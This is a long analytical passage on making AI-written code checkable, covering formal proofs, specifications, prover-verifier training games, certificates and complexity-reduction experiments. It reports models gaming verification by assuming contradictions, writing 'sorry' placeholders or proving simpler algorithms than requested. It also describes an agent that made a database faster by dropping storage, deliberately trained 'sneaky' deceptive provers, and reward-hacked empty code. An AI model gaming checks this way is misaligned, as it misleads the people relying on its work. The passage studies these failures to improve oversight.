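| GPT-5.3 Codex | 49.4%, 42.9% | 14.3%, 11.7% | 23.4%, 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.8%, 40.3% | 26.0%, 24.7% | 9.1%, 7.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41.6%, 30.5% | 7.8%, 6.5% | 5.2%, 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, best of ten attempts | 44.2%, 28.6% | 13.0%, 10.4% | 26.0%, 14.3% |

These models are old by late-2026 standards, so the pass rates are probably out of date. In April 2026, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* described a Microsoft team that had already used models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures in a few weeks.

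An AI judge rejected 12 of the 43 Dafny programs that Gemini had proved, and half of GPT-5.3 Codex's 18 Lean programs. The judge can be wrong, and Zhao and colleagues don't give separate counts for the two kinds of failure they found.

In one kind, the model avoids doing the proof. Verification languages let programmers assume a statement temporarily while they work on something else. If the model assumes a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, every other statement follows from it, including that the program is correct. In Lean, the model can write `sorry`, which marks a missing proof. Software can detect such tricks. Rao and colleagues' benchmark compares the list of basic assumptions before and after each proof and rejects the answer if the list has changed. But somebody has to run these checks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that people should test AI-written Lean code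 before relying on it, and says that nobody had yet done so systematically for the mathematics papers OpenAI released in October.

In the other kind, the model writes a valid proof, but for a simpler algorithm than the one requested. One example is union-find, which tracks which items belong to the same group. Each item points to another in its group, and the program finds an item's group by following the chain of pointers to an item that represents the whole group. With *path compression*, the program also points every item it passed directly to the representative, which shortens later searches. Models left out path compression. Unless the program keeps its chains short in some other way, following a chain of a million items could take a million steps every time.

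Both versions give the same answers, so both meet the specification. The simpler one is easier to prove correct because a search doesn't change the pointers. Path compression changes them during the search, so the proof also has to show that no item ends up in a different group.

This is a direct example of code losing speed to gain checkability, the property that a weaker verifier accepts correct outputs and rejects every incorrect one that a strong model can produce. Zhao and colleagues didn't ask for the same algorithms without proofs, so the models might sometimes have left out path compression anyway. But path compression takes only a line or two of ordinary code, so the difficulty of the proof is the more likely reason. The seL4 team also simplified their code to make it provable, but they kept the kernel about as fast as similar ones.

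The loss of speed is avoidable. In 2015, Arthur Charguéraud and François Pottier published a machine-checked proof that union-find with path compression is correct and fast. A specification that required speed would have ruled out the models' shortcut but made the tasks harder. Without that requirement, training models to prove their own answers might encourage the shortcut.

### Can people judge a specification?

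The main objection to this view is that people still have to review the specification, and they may be no better at that than at reviewing code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers. Each programmer saw ten short, correct functions, each with an AI-written postcondition, and decided whether the postcondition was correct. They recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

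Plain-English explanations didn't help overall. Inaccurate ones led to worse judgments than accurate ones, and made people more confident than no explanation did.

One of Kaufman and Murali's examples is a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The postcondition requires that if the answer is yes, the list contains two *unequal* numbers that close together. This is wrong for the list 2, 2, where the correct answer is yes because the numbers differ by zero. The postcondition also doesn't specify when the answer should be no, so a function that always answered no would satisfy it.

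The first fault makes it impossible to prove that the correct function meets the postcondition, so the failed proof may alert someone to the mistake, unless the model changes the function to fit. The second lets wrong code through, and a proof can't reveal it. Kaufman and Murali counted only the first kind as incorrect, so the 49% doesn't measure how well people notice the second, more dangerous kind. They also asked how completely each postcondition described its function, but the ratings were only weakly related to how many bugs the postcondition could catch (a correlation of 0.18).

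Attempting a proof does improve specifications. In the first stage of the seL4 proof, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the detailed design, and about half of these changes concerned bugs. As another safeguard, on some of their hardest tasks, Zhao and colleagues removed each part of a specification in turn and confirmed that the remaining parts would allow some unwanted behavior. If a sorting specification lost the rule that the output must contain the same items as the input, for instance, a program could satisfy it by returning any sorted list. This check shows that every part is needed, but it can't detect a requirement that nobody wrote down.

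A specification can leave out basic requirements. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The result passed its tests, and it could also have been proved correct if the specification had left out storage. Likewise, lean-zip's theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, so a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both copied their input unchanged would satisfy it.

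Even so, reviewers may do better with a specification than with code because they can spend longer on it. In s2n-bignum, the same formula for multiplication applies to separate versions of the code for two kinds of processor, and it will still apply after someone rewrites them for speed. A reviewer of ordinary code has to start again with each change.

### Which software has a short specification

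The amount of reading that a proof saves depends on why the code is complicated. The table compares three of the projects above with the banking system that must meet 30 regulatory requirements.

| Software | What people have to read | What the proof lets them skip |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication in s2n-bignum | About 15 lines | 162 machine instructions |
| seL4 | 4,900 lines | 7,500 lines of C |
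| The 123 libraries | One sentence about not crashing | Looking for crashes, but not for wrong answers |
| The banking system | All 30 requirements | Code that stores data or makes the system fast |

A specification can be much shorter than the code when most of the code is there to make a simple job fast. This is true of arithmetic, sorting, searching and any program with a slower version that people already trust. With a proof, readers don't have to work through what Moseley and Marks call accidental complexity, including the kind that makes code fast. Proof works for this kind of code even though simplification doesn't. It does what the zero-one principle did for the bitonic sorter, but it also works for programs with too many cases to test.

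Essential complexity stays, because the specification has to state everything users want. A formal version of the 30 requirements might be about as long as the code that implements them, and whoever writes it could misread a regulation just as easily. The special discount for the German government and the later deal with the French would each need a line in the specification. Some requirements, such as the shop's wish for well-written confirmation emails, can't be stated precisely. De Moura himself notes that zlib has a clear published standard and is simpler than a database engine, and that someone still has to decide what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system.

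Partial specifications are still useful for such software. A company could have a model prove that its billing system never crashes, that no customer can see another's account, and that every invoice equals the sum of its lines. Each of these claims is short enough to review carefully. The reviewer could then stop looking for those faults and spend that time checking the discounts.

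## Whether training for checkable answers costs accuracy

Most software has no complete specification, so people still have to judge much of what a model writes without a proof. A developer could make this easier by training the model to write answers that a weaker judge can check. But a model that has to satisfy a judge as well as find the right answer may solve fewer problems. The legibility tax is the size of that loss:

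legibility tax = accuracy when trained only to be correct − accuracy when trained to be correct and checkable

In the best-known measurements, which come from school mathematics, the loss in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to 20 percentage points or more. Much of the difference depends on whether the model has to reason and explain in the same text.

### The prover-verifier game

The training method comes from interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. In these proofs, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues turned this setup into a game between neural networks, and Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models.

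They define checkability with two conditions. Let *h*(*x*) be a helpful prover's solution to problem *x*, and *s*(*x*) a "sneaky" prover's solution, which is meant to deceive. For any solution *z*, correct(*x*, *z*) is 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if wrong. The verifier's score *v*(*x*, *z*) ranges from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept).

**Completeness:** for every *x*, correct(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1

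**Soundness:** for every *x* and every prover *s* of the same kind as *h*, if correct(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0 then *v*(*x*, *s*(*x*)) = 0

Completeness has to hold for only one prover, but soundness has to hold for every prover of the same kind, including those nobody has trained yet. Neural networks can't meet either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues look for high accuracy and a verifier that is hard to fool.

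In the game, one model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, depending on its instructions. A solution suits its role (*q* = 1) if it is correct and the role is helpful, or if it is incorrect and the role is sneaky. Otherwise *q* = 0. The prover's reward *r*(*v*, *q*) has to follow two rules:

*r*(*v*, 1) > *r*(*v*′, 0) for all scores *v* and *v*′

*r*(*v*, 1) > *r*(*v*′, 1) whenever *v* > *v*′

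The prover therefore always does better by playing its role, and better still if the verifier accepts its solution. The verifier does best by accepting correct solutions and rejecting incorrect ones.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that if the verifier moves first and the prover responds as well as it can, the game's equilibria are exactly the cases in which both conditions hold. If the verifier would accept even one wrong solution, the sneaky prover, which moves second, will submit that solution and the verifier will incur a loss. The verifier therefore does best by making no mistakes.

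The theorem assumes a perfect verifier is available and that provers can be any function. A perfect verifier could ignore the explanation and solve the problem itself, so the theorem doesn't show that the game makes solutions readable. Any pressure toward readable solutions has to come from using a verifier too weak to solve the problems alone.

#### How the rounds work

Kirchner and colleagues split the training problems in half, one half for each player, and repeated these steps:

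1. **Train the verifier.** It starts afresh and sees equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, some from the original prover and some from the provers of earlier rounds. It learns to score the correct solutions to a problem above the incorrect ones.
2. **Train the prover.** It also starts afresh. Its instructions ask for either a clear, correct solution or one with a subtle flaw, and reinforcement learning rewards it for convincing the verifier in that role.
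3. **Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data.** A trick that fooled the last verifier is now an example of what to reject, so the next prover has to find another.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the study, shows how the sneaky prover's tricks changed between rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplied correctly but gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15, which made her father 75. A reader can catch the first error by checking the arithmetic, but has to compare the second with the ages given in the problem.

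The reward that worked best in practice compares several solutions to the same problem. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, for an average of 0.5. Any solution below the average gets a reward of −1, whether it is right or wrong. A solution above the average gets a reward equal to its distance from the average if it suits the role, and minus that distance if it doesn't.

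| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Incorrect | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

This breaks the first rule of the theoretical game. In the helpful role, the correct but unconvincing solution in the third row earns less than the wrong but fairly convincing one in the second. Such a reward could easily reduce accuracy somewhat. Kirchner and colleagues chose it because the verifier learned poorly when the reward put correctness first. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style instead of checking the mathematics.

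### Accurate solutions that people couldn't judge

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school word problems. For comparison, they trained a prover only to get the right final answer, with no verifier. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it started solving each problem in several ways, and eventually most of the text was unintelligible.

Kirchner and colleagues then gave solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct. Half of the solutions they saw were correct, and they got no feedback on their judgments. After dropping four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had nearly 16,000 judgments. According to OpenAI, people made almost twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

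The prover trained with the game did better on this test. Its verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. By the last round, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the original model, which had learned from mathematics that people wrote. The helpful prover also solved more problems than the original model, but it improved only half as much as a model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness, a legibility tax of 20 points. If these figures and the half-sized improvement are both right, the original model solved about 40% of the problems.

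It is hard to know how much of the 20 points was unavoidable. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow, but they knew of no principled way to choose when. The contractors saw solutions from only two stages of that training, after 3,000 and 7,000 steps, so an earlier stop might have done as well as the game.

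When a model solves a problem several times, the reader needs only one of the solutions, so the others are accidental complexity. But they may have helped the model reach the right answer, because solving a problem twice is a good way to catch a mistake. If so, forcing the model to write one tidy solution would lower its accuracy.

Kirchner and colleagues list other reasons for caution. They used one dataset, whose problems are easy and have fairly standard solutions. In their earlier pilot study, ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have changed the results. Only the pilot showed that the later sneaky solutions were harder for people to catch. The finding that the helpful solutions stayed legible came from the larger study, which mixed the versions at random.

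#### Verifiers that were too weak or too strong

The training behaved similarly with verifiers from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured in compute, but failed outside that range. With a verifier one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote badly. One prover's answer to the question about Shawna's father repeatedly stated that it would define "useful concepts", then concluded that he paid 385 dollars.

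When the verifier was as big as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier stopped getting harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that badly chosen settings caused both failures, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself.

This matters for code review because developers can choose the size of a verifier but not the ability of the reviewers. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check, but every contractor who checked them could have solved the problems alone with a few more minutes. The result may not hold for harder work, such as a strong model's change to an operating system, because a small model that can check the change may rely on features that don't help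 a person.

The training also did not make the verifiers strictly sound. Kirchner and colleagues tested them by training new sneaky provers with three different rewards. After the first round, none of these provers fooled a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 steps. Two of the three still fooled the verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until round 4. A prover trained with more compute or a fourth reward might still succeed.

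### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated the loss in accuracy, because their prover had to reason and explain in a single text. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable solution. They also favored this split because pressure on a model's reasoning might teach the model to hide its intentions.

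Kim and Lee tried it. They trained a *solver* only for correct answers and then left it unchanged. A *translator* read the solver's work and wrote a new solution for the verifier. They also removed correctness from the definition of completeness. In the original version, the prover had to solve every problem. In theirs, the verifier has to accept a translation *t* whenever its answer is right:

if correct(*x*, *t*) = 1 then *v*(*x*, *t*) = 1

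The translator has to be *faithful*, meaning it keeps the solver's answer, right or wrong. A sneaky translator tries to argue for a wrong answer, so Kim and Lee gave it the right answer to avoid. They proved that equilibria of the new game correspond to faithful translators whose work is checkable. Their results on 1,024 test problems were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
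| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained with the original game | 22.3% |

Translation lowered accuracy by about one problem in 1,024. The small loss is unsurprising, because the translator's instructions contained the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer. Even a translator that wrote nonsense before the answer would have kept nearly all of the accuracy. The experiment is useful only if the translations were also easier to check, and Kim and Lee didn't test this with people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and better organised.

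The paper's own example suggests that shorter solutions weren't always clearer. The problem is to find how many books a library lends over two days if it lends 42 on the first and three times as many on the second. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator wrote that people borrowed 42 books on the first day and 3 × 42 = 126 on the second, then gave the answer as 168. It left out the addition, which it had included before training. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps but gave the answer as 126, so the reader has to supply the missing step to tell which answer is right. This is only one sample, but it shows why a correct final answer is poor evidence that a solution is legible.

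The 22.3% figure probably overstates the loss of accuracy. In Kim and Lee's experiment, the original game produced only about a quarter of the solver's improvement, compared with half in OpenAI's. Kim and Lee used small, old models, with Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the prover and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 as the verifier. They also changed several details of the training and stopped the original game after four rounds, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's scores. The verifier was smaller, but Alibaba had trained it on more than three times as much text, so training the two models had taken roughly equal amounts of computing. Roughly equal computing was one of the conditions in which the game failed in OpenAI's experiment.

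Kim and Lee also point out that their single model could not reason before writing its proof, and that this could have been a main cause of the low score. The strongest models of 2026 reason before they answer. That should remove the part of the accuracy loss that comes from having to reason within the explanation, though neither study tested such a model.

### Answers that come with a certificate

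Some answers are easy to check no matter how the model found them. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a tiny model, with under 7 million parameters, to take two numbers up to 10,000 and find their greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides both without a remainder. The model also had to prove each answer to a simple program.

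The proof consists of two whole numbers. To prove that *g* is the greatest common divisor of *a* and *b*, the model supplies *p* and *q* such that

*p* × *a* + *q* × *b* = *g*

and the program checks this equation and confirms that *g* divides both *a* and *b*. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53 and the proof is 1 and −1, because 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so it can't be larger than 53. The same reasoning works for every pair, which means that no proof can make the program accept a wrong answer.

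Amit and colleagues trained one version on answers alone, a second on answers with proofs, and a third on answers with proofs and some intermediate steps of Euclid's method, the standard way to calculate the divisor and the two numbers in the proof.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
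| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Training for checkable answers lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, or by 3.1 points if the user discards every answer without a valid proof. The intermediate steps had little effect on the answers but a large effect on the proofs. The verifier does not receive those steps, so the model could work through the problem in one text and submit a separate one, as Kim and Lee's system does.

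The model lost little accuracy because Euclid's method produces the proof almost as a by-product of the answer. The check takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions. Amit and colleagues also didn't have to train the verifier, so a prover had no learned weaknesses to exploit. They distinguish two guarantees. The verifier's soundness holds for every question and every prover, but the share of answers that a model proves is only an average over the questions people are likely to ask.

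Many useful answers have no known short certificate. If a program's answer is that a delivery van can visit 50 towns in under 1,000 km, it can output the route, and anyone can add up the distances. But there may be no short certificate for the answer that no such route exists.

A verifier can check far more if it can question the prover over several rounds. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that such a verifier can check answers to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, although the prover may need an impractical amount of time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory also assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly. People make mistakes, so a guarantee that holds for a program checking a certificate doesn't carry over to a person reading an explanation.

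### From maths answers to programs

To make code readable, one model (the solver) could write a working program and another (the translator) could rewrite it for the reviewer. The translation would be harder to check than in maths, because the rewritten program has to do the right thing on every input, while a maths translation only has to keep a single number, which a computer can compare instantly.

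Tests are a weak check on whether a translation preserves a program's behavior. If a translation changes the output on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests will miss the change about 99% of the time. Small error rates also add up. Kim and Lee's translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of problems. If a translator preserved the behavior of each function that often, and the failures were independent, a program of 100 functions would keep its behavior only 82% of the time. Rewriting a function is also much harder than copying a number from the instructions.

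A further difficulty is that in software the model's messy work may be the product, whereas in maths people can throw it away once they have the answer. For example, a translator could turn the fast leap-year function into the plain version, which any reviewer would approve. If the company then ships the plain version, it gets readable code but loses the speed. If it ships the fast version, the reviewer has approved a different program, one without the fast version's mistake about the year 102500.

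When code is hard to read because it has to be fast, separating the solver from the translator may therefore preserve accuracy but make the code slower, unless the company can prove that the solver's version and the translator's version behave the same way.

A translator could also just add comments to the program. Software can confirm that nothing else changed, so the program behaves exactly as before and runs just as fast. That would suit the bitonic sorter, whose method can be explained in a paragraph. But the reviewer has to decide whether the comments are true, and the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study became more confident when they read inaccurate explanations.

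#### Knowing which programs are correct

Rewarding the players also requires knowing which solutions are right. A school maths problem has one correct number, but for most programs the developer has only tests. The fast leap-year function would pass every test up to the year 9999, so the training would label it correct. A verifier that detected the function's limit and gave it a low score would lose reward for being right. With enough such training, the verifier would learn to predict which programs pass the tests, which the developer could already find out by running them.

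A formal specification solves this problem for the programs that have one. A proof makes a whole program checkable, as the two numbers did for a greatest common divisor. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses results from the Verus checker to train a model. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) adds an audit of each submitted program that can overrule the checker. The audit could catch a model that has proved something easier than its assigned task, as the models in Zhao and colleagues' test sometimes did.

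#### Checking code without retraining the model that writes it

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) used a prover-verifier game to judge programs rather than write them. They took correct Python solutions to programming challenges and, for each problem, had a model insert a subtle bug into a copy of one solution, typically by changing about seven characters. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, exchanged messages with the prover, GPT-4o, and had to decide whether a program did what its description required. Both models were trained over eight rounds.

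In the best versions of the game, where the verifier could question one or two provers over several turns, it was about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. Some of this gain may come from a weak baseline, because a more stable training method made the lone verifier much more accurate but changed the average accuracy of the others only slightly.

The experiment suggests a way to avoid a legibility tax, though it doesn't measure one, since nobody trained a model to write clearer programs. If a reviewer can find more bugs by questioning a second model, the program can stay as it is, with no loss of accuracy or speed. But the review takes longer, and the second model could persuade the reviewer of something wrong.

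A company could instead have a model write twenty programs for the same task, discard those that fail the tests, and keep the one that a weaker model can check most easily. *Diversifying to Verify* (2026) examines how such programs can differ in how easy they are to verify. This method takes more computing, but it avoids the loss of accuracy that training for checkable answers might cause. It helps only if at least one of the twenty programs is both correct and clear.

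Certificates also work for some ordinary code. Suppose a model writes an extremely fast and unreadable function for greatest common divisors. If the function also returns *p* and *q*, the reviewer only has to understand this:

```c
bool gcd_ok(int64_t a, int64_t b, int64_t g, int64_t p, int64_t q) {
    return g > 0 && a % g == 0 && b % g == 0 && p * a + q * b == g;
}
```

A program that calls this check after every calculation will never use a wrong answer, as long as the numbers are positive and their products don't overflow. It might get no answer, but it can then use a slower method. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher built checks like this into LEDA, their library of algorithms, after a bug in its test for whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines.

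The approach works for sorting, route planning and many other calculations whose answers are easier to check than to find. It helps little with a billing system, where the only way to check a customer's discount may be to apply all the rules again.

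## Whether simpler AI code is less often correct

Software like the billing system doesn't come with a short proof that its answers are correct, so somebody has to read the code. Simpler code would be easier to read, but the model might get more of it wrong. Researchers can test this by having a model write programs for the same tasks with and without some push towards simplicity, and then running hidden tests on both sets. If the programs written with the push are simpler and pass as many tests as the others, the extra complexity in the others was accidental for those tasks.

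When simpler programs fail more tests, the model may have removed something necessary or made mistakes while rewriting that a better programmer would have avoided. The result also depends on what the tests check. A program that loses an untested error check will still count as equally correct, and a plain program that runs ten times slower may too. These experiments can therefore reveal bloat, but they provide little evidence about code that is hard to read because it has to be fast.

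### Telling an agent which functions are too complex

Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran this test on coding agents in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*. Each time an agent changed code, a program measured the changed functions and sent the agent a list of those with a cyclomatic complexity above 6, highest first. The agent could then rewrite them before continuing.

Any message after every edit might change an agent's behavior, so a control group received reminders just as often, with the same advice but no measurements. The advice was to simplify nested conditions, move separate jobs into named helper functions and merge repeated branches, while putting correctness first. Other groups got a list of lines that the agent's own tests had not run (the coverage list), both lists, or no message.

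Two of the models have downloadable weights (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two are proprietary (GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5). They worked on three Python benchmarks. Agents rebuild libraries from their specifications in Commit0, keep extending their own programs in SlopCodeBench, and update existing projects to the next release in SWE-EVO.

The table shows SlopCodeBench results for agents given the complexity list as well as the reminder. A branch is a point where the code can take one of two paths. The last column shows the percentage-point change in the share of hidden tests passed, with its 95% interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data).

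| Model | Erosion with reminder only | Change in erosion | Change in branches | Change in tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.428 | −16% | +1.9 (−0.7 to +4.5) |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.529 | −16% | −1.4 (−4.2 to +1.4) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.045 | −4% | +1.5 (−6.1 to +9.1) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 | −14% | 0.0 (−2.8 to +2.8) |

Erosion almost disappeared. The reminder alone had already lowered Haiku's erosion by 0.383, so little erosion remained to remove. On Commit0, the list lowered erosion by between 0.070 and 0.266. On SWE-EVO, most of the code predated the agent's work, so the changes were tiny, and only two of the four models showed a clear reduction.

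No model showed a detectable change in correctness on any of the three benchmarks with either the complexity list or both lists, but a real change could have gone undetected. When Chapados and colleagues combined the four models' results on SlopCodeBench, agents with both lists passed 1.7 percentage points fewer tests than agents with the reminder (interval −3.6 to +0.1). A second analysis, which modelled the counts of passed tests directly, put the odds of passing a test with both lists at 0.82 times the odds with the reminder (0.70 to 0.96). That would lower a 75% chance of passing to about 71%. Counting runs that produced no result as failures widened the 1.7-point gap to 4.0 points.

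Simplicity may not have caused this loss, if there was one. With the complexity list alone, erosion fell just as far and the combined change in correctness was +0.3 points (−1.2 to +1.8). With the coverage list alone, the change in correctness was +0.1 points. Agents that got both lists had to write more tests and rewrite functions within the same token limit, so they may have run short of tokens. Or they may have cut too much, since they removed 17% to 21% of the branches, more than agents with the complexity list alone.

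Asking for simple code could reduce correctness somewhat more than the comparison with the control group shows, because that group's reminder also asked for simple code. Compared with no message, the reminder changed correctness on SlopCodeBench by −1.4 points (interval −3.3 to +0.5) and the share of SWE-EVO updates that passed every test by −3.2 points (interval −6.1 to −0.2).

On the other two benchmarks, the estimates for both lists were slightly positive. The gain on Commit0 came mostly from fewer runs ending in code that the test suite could not load or finish. Without those runs, the gain was only 0.1 points.

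The average share of tests passed can also hide losses that matter. Suppose 100 programs have 50 tests each, and simplification makes five of the programs fail one more test each. The average falls by only 0.1 percentage points, but up to five programs that passed every test no longer do. This may partly explain why the earlier SlopCodeBench prompts seemed to reduce correctness more for GPT-5.5, since that comparison counted only checkpoints that passed every test.

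### How much complexity really went away

Splitting large functions lowers erosion without removing any decisions, so Chapados and colleagues measured erosion again with the splits undone. In the programs from both groups, they counted every function called from only one place as part of its caller. On SlopCodeBench, this shrank the reduction for GLM from 0.527 to 0.076. Across DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, only 8% to 18% of the reduction remained.

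Of the 20 largest reductions in the DeepSeek and GLM runs, 17 divided the code into named pieces that a programmer could test separately. A reader may well find this easier, but still has to check every decision.

The number of branches in the whole program is a better guide to what the agents removed, because splitting functions doesn't change it. On SlopCodeBench it fell by 14% to 21% for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, depending on the model and on whether it got one list or two. On Commit0 it fell by 16% for Luna but changed by less than 4% for DeepSeek and GLM. The agents reduced erosion mostly by rearranging code and partly by removing branches.

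If correctness did not fall, between a seventh and a fifth of the branches in those three models' SlopCodeBench programs were accidental. By Brooks's arithmetic, removing a fifth of what a reviewer reads makes the review at most 1.25 times as fast.

This estimate could be too high or too low. It is too high if an agent left out a feature that no test covers, because the feature's branches were left out too. It is also too high if the agent replaced branches with a table, as the reminder suggested. Seven if-statements for seven options can become a lookup in a seven-row table, but the reader still has seven facts to check. The estimate may be too low because agents had no reason to look for needless branches in functions already at or below 6, and because the control group had been simplifying as well.

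Complexity can also come from the way a company sets up its agents. Ashrafi (2026), in *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had two GPT-4o models write 164 short functions in six set-ups. The simplest was a single coder, and the others added an analyst who planned the work, a tester who criticised the code without running it, or a debugger who ran it and repaired failures. Three set-ups produced code 50% to 130% more complex than the other three did, and it was correct no more often. The difference in complexity remained when Ashrafi compared only the programs that passed their tests.

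All three complex set-ups included an analyst. Adding a debugger to the analyst and coder lowered the complexity, and adding the tester raised it again. GPT-4o is an old model and the functions were easy, but it also wrote simpler correct programs for the same tasks, so the extra complexity was accidental.

### Rewarding quality in training

A developer could instead train a model to prefer tidy code. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, did this with three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and 200 Python problems. GRPO, the method that compares a group of answers to the same problem, used this reward:

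reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × correctness + 0.5 × quality

The format score is 1 for a single well-formed block of code, and the correctness score is the share of tests passed. The quality score is 1 ÷ (1 + *W*), where *W* is the total weight of the problems that automatic checkers find. Weights range from 0.5 for a trivial problem to 10 for a critical one.

These weights heavily favor tidiness. A program that fails every test but has no quality problems earns 0.7, more than the 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.64 earned by a program that passes every test but has one medium problem (*W* = 2.5). The results below compare each model with a copy trained without the quality part.

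| Model | Tests passed, without and with | Quality, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56.7%, 69.0% | 0.77, 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1%, 60.9% | 0.86, 0.89 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 30.5%, 21.7% | 0.79, 0.86 |

OLMo's correctness fell by 8.8 points, which doesn't fit Robeyns and Aitchison's conclusion that correctness did not suffer. OLMo was the weakest model, and tidying wrong programs may have been an easier way for it to earn reward than fixing them. The figures have no margins of error, so chance could also explain part of this loss and part of Qwen's large gain.

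One of their examples shows that the improvement could be mixed. The function adds up the items of a list at positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. The copy of the model trained without the quality reward wrote code to handle an error that could never happen, because the function had already limited the positions to the length of the list. The quality-trained copy left that out but added a special case for an empty list, which the rest of the function would have handled.

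### Steering a model towards readable code

Steering changes a model while it runs and leaves its training alone. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, showed models pairs of programs that differed in their comments, their names or their cyclomatic complexity. From the differences in activations, they worked out a direction **d** for each of the three qualities. They then added the directions at chosen strengths *c* while the model was answering:

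new activations = old activations + *c*₁**d**₁ + *c*₂**d**₂ + *c*₃**d**₃

They kept the directions perpendicular to one another so that a push towards more comments, for example, would interfere less with a push towards simpler control flow.

In three models with 13 to 14 billion parameters, stronger steering improved judgments of readability but reduced correctness. With tuned steering strengths, correctness fell by 0.79% for a DeepSeek model, 0.95% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.28% for Code Llama.

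However, Gao and colleagues measured correctness by having the model pick the correct program out of four. They did not run programs that the steered models wrote, so the loss in written code could be larger or smaller. The theorem they present as a limit on the damage gives only an upper bound on accuracy, which gets lower as the steering gets stronger. Accuracy could still fall far below that bound.

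### What happens at equal cost

Most research on code quality doesn't settle whether improving quality makes code less correct. In the 628 studies that Kadam reviewed, 561 results showed an improvement in the intended quality (readability, speed or security). Correctness rose in 257 of these, fell in 27, was unchanged or mixed in 116, and went unreported in 161. The low number of falls is encouraging, but researchers are less likely to publish a method that breaks programs.

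Kadam also found that methods built around one automatic score tend to game it. An effectively empty program scored a perfect 100 on the Maintainability Index, a widely used measure. A model rewarded only for quality learned to write empty code or nothing but comments. In another study, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that satisfied a security checker. Chapados and colleagues' agents could have gamed the limit of 6 in a similar way, which is why the hidden tests and the branch counts matter.

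Comparisons can also be unfair when one method calls the model more often than another. A method that revises a program three times makes four calls, so it should be compared with four attempts instead of one. Kadam ran ten methods on four models, with the same number of calls for each method. The reference method, best-of-*n*, had the model write several programs, discarded those that failed the public tests, and kept the remaining program with the fewest issues flagged by automatic checkers.

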